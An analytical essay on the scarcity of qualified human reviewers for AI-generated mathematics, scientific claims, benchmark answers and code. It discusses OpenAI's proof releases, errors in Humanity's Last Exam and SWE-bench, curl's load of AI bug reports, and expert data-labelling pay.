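Even deciding what to read took mathematicians work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed just by the abstracts, which OpenAI had gathered into a guide of about 40 pages. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Mathematicians routinely save time by dismissing badly written proofs from unknown authors, which usually works because such proofs are seldom right. It works less well when the proof may come from a model that has solved other hard problems. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems.

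If 42% of the 372 families have Lean proofs, about 215 do not. At First Proof's rate of three referees per problem, those families would need about 650 referees, each with expertise in the relevant area of mathematics. Some people could review several families, but the human solutions to First Proof's problems were at most 12 pages long, and a proof of a major conjecture may take much longer to read. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, which would have delayed the ones that most needed human readers.

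Public checking since then has been patchy. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the release, said that the batch contains solutions to hundreds of open questions but has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI promised to keep adding Lean proofs and corrections, and to fund workshops where mathematicians can study the results. Infobae reported on 29 November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, the same share as seven weeks earlier, though it may have repeated the old figure. It also mentioned corrections to manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions.

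Other sources of AI proofs have added to the queue. The website Left to Solve invites people to use their AI agents on 45,232 open problems, and press coverage on 1 December reported that 2,616 had been solved. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a post on a blog hostile to the project, objects that thousands of submissions have passed a mechanical check but still await adjudication, and that many address the wrong mathematical question. The complaint is plausible despite the blog's bias, because a proof checker cannot verify that the problem entered is the one intended.

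### Few errors, or few readers?

Optimists can reasonably point out that many mathematicians read OpenAI's release hoping to find mistakes. The company had angered thousands of them weeks before, the files were open to everyone, and a flaw in a celebrated claim would have made news. Yet the known withdrawals came from one sign error. Leech and colleagues regard withdrawals and repairs on this scale as normal for frontier mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who criticised OpenAI for not publishing the problems its model failed to solve, also expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He does think some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

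This is real evidence, particularly for the most famous claims, which presumably drew the most readers. How much it says about the rest depends on how many manuscripts a qualified judge has actually read closely. The number of serious errors that come to light is roughly

$$\text{manuscripts} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of the errors that readers find}$$

If one in 200 of the 722 manuscripts has a fatal error and readers find every one, there should be about 3.6 withdrawals. The expected number is the same if one in ten has a fatal error and readers have found only 5% of these errors. Three withdrawals are therefore consistent with either an almost entirely sound collection or one with about 70 undiscovered fatal errors. The Lean proofs make the second possibility less likely, but only for the manuscripts that have such proofs.

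Checking a random sample of the manuscripts would reveal far more about the collection than counting complaints from the current unorganized checking. In June, First Proof's referees graded 39 solutions in two days. If referees examined 39 manuscripts chosen at random from those without Lean proofs and found no fatal errors, the rate of fatal errors among the rest would be below about 8% with 95% confidence, assuming that the referees missed nothing. This would take perhaps another thirty specialists, and more time if the proofs were longer.

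### Five readers for 1,147 pages

OpenAI's next large claim went to a committee before the public could read it. On 26 October 2026 the company announced progress on the Yang–Mills problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the problem requires proving that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence, not the mass gap. It also claimed related results about quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong force) and what it described as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics.

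*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a critical physics blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes OpenAI's timetable. The model had written its proof in ordinary mathematical prose by 9 September, and OpenAI finished translating it into Lean on 16 October. The company said it waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex.

The Nobel laureate David Gross led the committee. Its other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, according to the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант (*AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса*, 2026). Few groups could be better qualified. Jaffe helped found the Clay Institute, and he and Edward Witten wrote the official statement of the problem. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, which few others had continued. Witten told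 Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

On 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, the committee said it was satisfied. Its members had not followed all of the 1,147-page prose proof, which they said "we do not claim to fully understand". They had checked that the Lean version, which runs to around a million lines of code, proved a statement corresponding to the problem, and relied on the computer to check the steps. This let five people verify in two weeks a proof that might have taken them years to read. But they still could not explain why the result is true, which Gross's group had planned to spend considerable effort working out.

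*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the Columbia blog, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence, showing that a sequence of approximations has some limit without showing much about what the limit is like. The post quotes Jaffe and Witten's problem statement, which excludes this kind of proof unless the author also establishes further properties of the theory. The tone is polemical, but the objection concerns a specific sentence in a public document, and checking the proof in Lean could not answer it. Answering it takes people who understand the problem's purpose. Witten, who is one of them, called the proof a "very important milestone" but guessed that the mass gap remains far off.

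The committee at first kept the prose proof private, and OpenAI's own advisory group on mathematics called for its immediate release. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that by late November the committee had given way and published all 1,147 pages. Other groups had already set AI agents to derive readable explanations from the Lean code within hours of its release. The committee's published assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the claims in prose. According to the same post, the committee's assessments of the other two parts, on quantum chromodynamics and the supposed completion of the Standard Model, were still highly incomplete.

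## How many people can judge specialised science?

The physicists who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could leave a computer to check its steps, but a biologist usually has to wait for an experiment to find out whether an enzyme does what a model predicts. Science is also harder to judge because specialists learn much of what they know at the laboratory bench and never write it down, and because a finding's value depends largely on whether it is new, which a reader can't tell from the finding itself.

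*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) calls a field "witness-admitting" if people can expose a wrong answer with something short and easy to check, such as a counterexample or a failing test. When First Proof's referees constructed a counterexample to a model's lemma, any mathematician could confirm it without reading the rest of the proof. Marro and colleagues tested their approach only on mathematics and note that wrong answers in some fields can't be exposed this way. Scientific claims vary. A chemist can show that an equation is wrong by pointing out that the masses don't add up. But one exam question for AI models is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and showing that an answer is wrong requires an anatomical study or a dissection.

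### Checking the answers to Humanity's Last Exam

The hummingbird question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that they offered $500,000 in prizes and rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the rest, but did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

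Rejecting the questions that models get right also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. If a contributor supplies a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 got past the models. Suppose each attempt was a different question, 5% had a wrong official answer, and no model gave the same wrong answer. All 3,500 of those questions would then have reached the reviewers and made up about 27% of what they saw. Any developer who collects only the expert questions that its model fails has the same problem.

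In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own agent to search the literature and recruited independent specialists, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and describes these answers as incorrect or misleading.

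A conflict with the literature is strong evidence of a mistake, but not proof. Phan and colleagues deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments, and they say that outside reviewers and literature searches often can't verify such knowledge. A contributor may have found in the lab that a published claim is wrong, or may have misread an experiment. People who have done similar work are best placed to tell which.

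The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts reviewed each question, and its author could reply. After this process, the experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public test, based on two audits of 200 questions each. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

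The gap between 18% and 29% partly reflects different methods, since FutureHouse compared answers with published papers while the organisers let authors defend their answers. Both groups also had an interest in the result, because FutureHouse was demonstrating its search agent and the organisers were defending their test. But even on the organisers' figures, qualified reviewers were not convinced by nearly one in five official answers in these subjects. A developer who used the answers as reference judgements could penalise a good judge for a correct judgement.

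In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists assessed each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and experts on the team weighed the evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and the team's own experts decided on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Many revisions fixed only an explanation or notation, so the number of wrong answers was much smaller. The models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the researchers had corrected the question or its answer. This supports the corrections, but not independently, because the models' answers had helped to identify suspicious items.

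Zhai and colleagues could not establish whether the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the test, were valid. They labelled each one with the expertise needed to resolve it. Some needed an authoritative source or knowledge the team lacked, while others rested on unusual assumptions or had caused disagreement among the experts.

The sciences differed from one another. Among the items that did not pass the first check, reviewers found 38.2% of the answers in biology and medicine to be wrong, close to the 36.8% in mathematics. In physics and engineering, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and remained uncertain about roughly two thirds or more. Physics and engineering were therefore harder to check than biology, at least for questions with short answers. The uncertainty in physics may be due as much to which specialists the team could recruit as to the questions themselves.

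### Sixty questions without a human score

FrontierScience, OpenAI's test of scientific reasoning, shows how hard it can be to recruit the right specialists. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with 45 scientists to write its research questions, each of which should take a researcher at least three to five hours. They left testing scientists on the questions to future work, because the questions are so specialised that a fair human score may require finding experts in each speciality and combining their answers into a consensus. GPQA has an expert score, but its experts only had to work in the relevant field.

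Having three people solve each of the 60 questions in the published research set would take a modest 540 to 900 hours, or roughly 70 to 110 expert-days. Recruiting the solvers is harder. One question concerns chemical changes to phthalocyanines, a family of dyes, and another concerns waves in a magnetised plasma. Few people could attempt both, and nobody can help set the human score for a question they wrote. If every question needed its own three specialists, the test would need 180 people, four times as many as wrote it.

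Without a human score, a developer can't tell how a model compares with specialists. When Wang and colleagues released the test, the best models solved 25% of the research questions. That score could have been far below or fairly close to what a specialist would manage in an afternoon.

FrontierScience also does not show how often scientists disagree. At least two other experts reviewed each research question, and the team discarded any question on which the reviewers and its author could not agree. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it removes the disputed cases that a judge of real research would have to assess.

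### The authors as judges

The people who posed a research question are often the easiest qualified judges to find. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had such people grade AI-written papers. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles earlier data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question without access to the original paper. Researchers who wrote the originals then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

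They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experimental choices in the persona paper "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that after a few signals from inside the model failed, the other agent concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewers praised the literature searches and found some minor results interesting. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the method still shows what judging such work requires.

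Nearly any machine-learning researcher could have seen that these papers were unfit to publish. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and the persona paper had no figures in its main text, whereas the original had 15. Some criticisms required specialist knowledge. Nguyen, for example, recognised that the agent's contribution closely followed two earlier papers. Many more reviewers would have missed that flaw in a competent, well-presented paper.

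Eleven people wrote the two original papers, seven for one and four for the other, and they had spent months on the questions. Other researchers in the same subfields could probably have reached a sound verdict with enough time. Once the papers are public, more people can learn enough to judge an answer, but a model can also look up the findings. The questions are therefore most useful as a test before publication, when the fewest people are ready to grade the answers.

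AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts. One reviewer available to the agents was given only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in many rounds of revision. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record, and Kirgis and colleagues had no good AI-written paper to test it on. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The AI reviews also listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, while the human experts knew which mattered most.

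The original authors were not neutral, because they knew an AI system had written the papers and they had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. First Proof could hide which system had written each proof, but a fair comparison is harder to arrange when the judge has spent months on the same question. The reviews also took days of expert time, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

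### Who knows whether a finding is new?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual genetic system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After 21 hours they had picked out a promising candidate, an odd-looking enzyme with a repeating pattern of DNA beside its gene. The pattern resembles one in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

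Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Claude's main contribution to be spotting an array of RNA molecules and a protein associated with the enzyme. Mestre said his group had found this more than a year earlier. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

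An outside specialist could check some of Anthropic's claim by looking for the repeating pattern in the sequence data and searching the literature to see whether anyone had published it. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier publication about the system but acknowledged that previous research had identified the enzyme. But even an expert in gene editing couldn't know what was in unpublished files in Copenhagen. Only Mestre's group and anyone they had told could know that someone had already made the discovery, and the group had an obvious interest in receiving credit for it. Until they publish, other scientists can't fully compare the two findings.

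The dispute also concerns whether Claude reasoned its way to the result. Mestre's group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. An independent rediscovery would still be impressive, but Claude would deserve much less credit for repeating something from its training data. A biologist can't tell which happened by reading the result. That would require examining Anthropic's training data and records, which outsiders do not have.

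What the system does is a separate question that an experiment could settle. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own announcement. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, because they don't demonstrate gene editing or explain how the system works. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's researchers had not yet determined what the viral sequences do. In this case, experienced scientists could agree on what was missing but could not supply it without experiments.

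### How far reviewers agree on merit

Scientists also have to judge whether a correct and original result is important. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference tested how consistently its reviewers do this by sending the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of both experiments, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions to accept or reject, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

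To see how much agreement this represents, suppose that each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and that the other committee rejects a share *p* of those. The two committees then disagree on

$$2ap$$

of all papers, because each has its own set of acceptances that the other rejected. If they disagree on a quarter of the papers and *p* is one half, *a* must also be about a quarter. Out of 1,000 papers, each committee would accept 250, and 125 of these would be the same. Committees choosing at random would have about 62 acceptances in common, and committees in perfect agreement would have 250. The actual committees were therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

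Reviewers may disagree less often about facts than about which papers to accept. A committee chooses papers partly for their originality and importance, on which sensible people can differ, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the main arguments without checking every line. Some reviewers are also poorly matched to their papers because the conference partly automates the assignments. The experiments measure how consistently a large conference makes decisions, so they probably understate how well a few carefully chosen specialists would agree. They also cover only machine learning, and laboratory scientists may agree more or less often. But a developer who wants to train a model to choose promising research needs judgements of merit like these, and one committee's decisions don't reliably predict another's.

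### Too few judges, or judges who disagree

More experts would help when the problem is finding anyone qualified. They could supply FrontierScience's human score, grade more AI-written papers, and resolve some of the 689 doubtful questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They would have to come from the right specialities, because more immunologists would not help with a question about plasma waves.

Extra experts can also resolve a disagreement if one of them knows something the others don't. In the organisers' review of Humanity's Last Exam, over a quarter of the objections disappeared after more people had looked at the question and its author had replied. The rest remained, so adding reviewers doesn't resolve every disagreement, even on questions with short factual answers.

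Averaging helps with differences in personal taste. Kirgis and colleagues report that half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective. Suppose this applies to each reviewer's score and that reviewers' tastes are independent. If two separate panels of *k* reviewers score the same papers, the correlation between their average scores is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

One reviewer per panel gives a correlation of 0.5, three give 0.75, and nine give 0.9. Moving from three reviewers to nine makes the result more repeatable but triples the demand for already scarce reviewers. As with majority voting, adding reviewers also doesn't correct a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for familiar methods.

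When reviewers disagree because the evidence doesn't exist yet, adding reviewers won't settle the question. A hundred more biologists could read Anthropic's account of ART and still not know what the system does, so one laboratory running the right experiment would be more useful.

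## How many people can judge changes to a large codebase?

Developers can run a program within minutes, so unlike biologists, they rarely have to wait months for evidence. They also write automated tests, which feed a program chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But a change can pass every test and still clash with the program's design or open a security hole.

Suppose an AI agent speeds up a company's internal website by looking up each employee's permissions once an hour instead of at every click. The change passes all the tests, but the company relied on the constant lookups to shut out people it had just dismissed, who now keep their access for up to an hour. A good programmer who had never worked on the site could easily approve the change. The maintainers, who look after a program and decide which changes to accept, are the most likely to object.

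### The bus factor

Software engineers use the term "bus factor" for the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a bus, before a project lacked the knowledge to continue. Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so estimates usually rely on who wrote the code. A crude estimate is the smallest number of people who together made more than half of a project's commits (recorded changes).

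By that count, curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, has a bus factor of one. It has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, made his 20,000th commit in January 2026, out of a total of 37,604 (53%), according to his blog (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026).

However, people can judge code they did not write, and they forget code they wrote a decade ago. A presentation by Stenberg (2026) names seven members of curl's security team, and in *The pressure* (2026), he stresses that curl is not a one-man project. The work may also be more concentrated in one person than in most projects, since Stenberg typically spends 50 hours a week on curl. Still, seven people is few for a program with hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

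A good programmer can learn an unfamiliar program by working on it for long enough, which is probably easier than retraining in another branch of mathematics. But much of what someone learns about curl doesn't help them judge a change to a web browser, so each large program needs its own judges.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The research organisation METR measured how often maintainers disagree with test results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model proposes a change to fix each problem, and the change passes if it satisfies tests based on the project's own fix.

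In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a program. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, or added to the program. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

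The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, so they would have sent back about a third of the work their own projects had approved. METR therefore treated 68% as the best achievable score and scaled the models' results to match. The models' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below their test pass rate before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from a sample of 47 and has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars leave out.

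Some rejected changes passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts failed only on code quality instead of failing the tests, so maintainers had to catch faults that the tests did not.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better. METR also thinks that better prompting could fix many of the complaints about quality. Unlike human contributors, the models could not revise their work after feedback. But the jobs were small, and the original human fixes averaged about 17 lines. Training a model to pass these tests would have rewarded many changes that maintainers did not want.

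### The labour of checking the tests

Tests can also reject correct work, and finding out how often takes a lot of skilled labour. To screen problems for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI, a research institute, was confident that only 5–10% of those 500 were flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. They concluded that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Even if the benchmark's other 362 problems had no faults, 16% of the full set would be faulty. In one case,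 the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

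| | Screening for SWE-bench Verified | Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Audit of SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reviewed | 1,699 | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per problem | 3 | At least 6 | 5 |
| Individual reviews | 5,097 | At least 828 | 1,430 |
| Result | 500 kept | 82 faulty | 249 broken |

This adds up to more than 7,300 individual reviews. If each took half an hour, which is only a guess, the reviews would have taken about 460 expert-days. The reviewers also had an easier job than a maintainer, because they could compare the tests with a written description and a known solution.

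AI can do part of this work. OpenAI also had agents investigate the 286 suspicious tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken. That is most of what five engineers per task found, and it took far less human time. But the engineers were more than twice as likely to conclude that a task's main fault was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the audit does not show how many faults the filter missed.

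### Twice as many changes to review

Companies also have to review the changes that AI agents make in everyday work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025.

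The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

If these percentages start from the same baseline as the volume, there were 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. The number with a human reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the company produced far more code than reviewers could examine.

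Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. describe the share of pull requests the company merged as essentially flat, although a footnote gives a drop from 91% to 85%. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

The study can't rule out that much of the old human review added little, or that the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it, but its measures are weak evidence about review quality. A steady merge rate means less when approval has become easier to get. Developers also undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and on the website with hourly permission checks, that might not happen until a dismissed employee logged in. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code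 that is hard to maintain, and they interpret the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Less review could also leave fewer people able to judge changes in the future, because developers learn a program partly by reading one another's changes. This probably matters most in older programs, where more of the relevant history is unwritten. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

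Open-source projects show a less consistent decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it depends largely on who submits the changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of pull requests written by people with AI help came from contributors with no ownership of the code they changed. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. If reviewers need to know the program to judge changes well, these changes need such reviewers most.

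### Half a million lines in 11 days

Tests can replace much more human judgement when a program already has very thorough ones. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had an interest in presenting the project as a success.

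In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the main check on the rewrite was Bun's existing test suite, which contains a million assertions (checks of the program's behaviour). The tests are in TypeScript, so they worked just as well on the Rust version. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also rejects many kinds of memory error that Zig allows. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished a first translation in about two days, but none of it compiled, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took them about 12 more hours.

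At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to find reasons it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that would have freed the same memory twice, which the compiler had accepted. Sumner monitored the process and read some of the output. When he found a problem, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

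Sumner could not have judged the translation by reading it all, because it added over a million lines, which would take about 250 working days to read at 500 lines an hour. Yet Anthropic has used the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison inspected his copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports the claim that Anthropic had switched.

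The task suited this approach unusually well. The Zig program already defined what the Rust version should do, and Sumner kept its design, so nobody had to decide whether a new feature belonged in Bun. He had also written the first version, so he was as qualified as anyone to judge the new one. A developer who wants an AI agent to redesign a program or write one from scratch does not start with a million checks for correct behavior. Even with those checks, the same test suite had not prevented the crashes and memory leaks that led Sumner to abandon Zig.

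### More reports than curl can read

Maintainers of open-source projects have to judge whatever strangers send them. The curl project used to pay bug bounties to people who found security flaws. In January 2026 it received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the payments on 1 February to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, many of them written by AI.

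Good reports, also written with AI, soon replaced the worthless ones, which increased the workload. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team has to verify each claim and assess its severity. If the flaw is real, they also write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. In slides from October, Stenberg (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026) puts the time at "hours to days per issue" and notes that better reports take longer.

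Most of this effort goes into reports that don't describe a vulnerability. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, a Swedish article from earlier in the year, 15–16% of reports are confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% are ordinary bugs. Stenberg finds AI very good at spotting bugs but still weak at understanding whether they matter for security. That depends on how people use curl and what an attacker could control, which curl's maintainers know best.

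The team refused all vulnerability reports in July. When it reopened in August, it received seven in the first week, far fewer than it had feared. But Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026 describes several days with about ten new reports a day. If each took four hours, they would occupy five of the security team's seven members full time.

Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the team is hard to enlarge because the work requires an unusual set of advanced skills and mostly happens in private. He wants more companies to pay for support so that curl can employ more people. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, which lets anyone help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says that over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be judged less than high severity. Public reporting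 should widen the pool of helpers, although they will still need to understand curl. The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents have written.

Other projects face the same pressure. Elektroniktidningen lists 27 that have confirmed the trend to Stenberg, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python.

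On 5 November, a free Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined a few days earlier sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The service rated one as medium severity and the rest as low, and suggested fixes for many of them. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the curl team had not yet analysed when Stenberg published *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) on 18 November.

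## Can higher pay enlarge the pool of judges?

Stenberg hopes company money will let curl employ more people. AI developers are trying the same approach on a much larger scale, and tens of thousands of professionals now earn money by judging model outputs.

### A gig economy for professionals

Developers find many of these experts through companies that recruit them, assign them to projects and sell the resulting data. Mercor, founded in 2023, works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its competitors include Surge AI, Turing and Handshake AI, an offshoot of a job site for students. The CNN article *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) cites an estimate by an analyst at the data firm PitchBook that the market is worth at least $17 billion.

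Gold describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao asks a model questions that a patient or doctor might ask, such as whether a child with a fever needs to see someone, and steps in when an answer is misleading or alarmist. Mercor's experts grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria they write after consulting others in their field. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, is on a team of 40 that writes tasks based on fictional families, while another team reviews the model's responses. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* reports that she earns as much from 20 hours a week of this as from 40 hours of social work.

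Most published pay figures come from Mercor's own advertisements. The table draws on Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article; Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report; and a Substack post by gadallon, *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*

| Work | Advertised hourly pay | Reported by |
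|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance specialists | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Specialists in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code | $90–150 | gadallon |
| Poets | Up to $150 | Mint |
| Biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience | $60–80 | gadallon |
| Video editors | Up to $45 | Mint |

These rates seem to depend more on what people can earn elsewhere than on how rare their judgement is. A good judge of a laboratory protocol is probably no easier to find than a good judge of a financial memo, but biologists usually earn less than bankers. A developer that needs scientists can therefore outbid a university quite cheaply.

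### What a large roster contains

Mercor's size depends on what one counts. It hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint, and about 30,000 people were working for it by the hour in February 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has since claimed a network of more than 100,000. Mercor says on its website, in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, that "millions of domain experts" share over $4 million a day, which would average about $2 each if there were two million of them.

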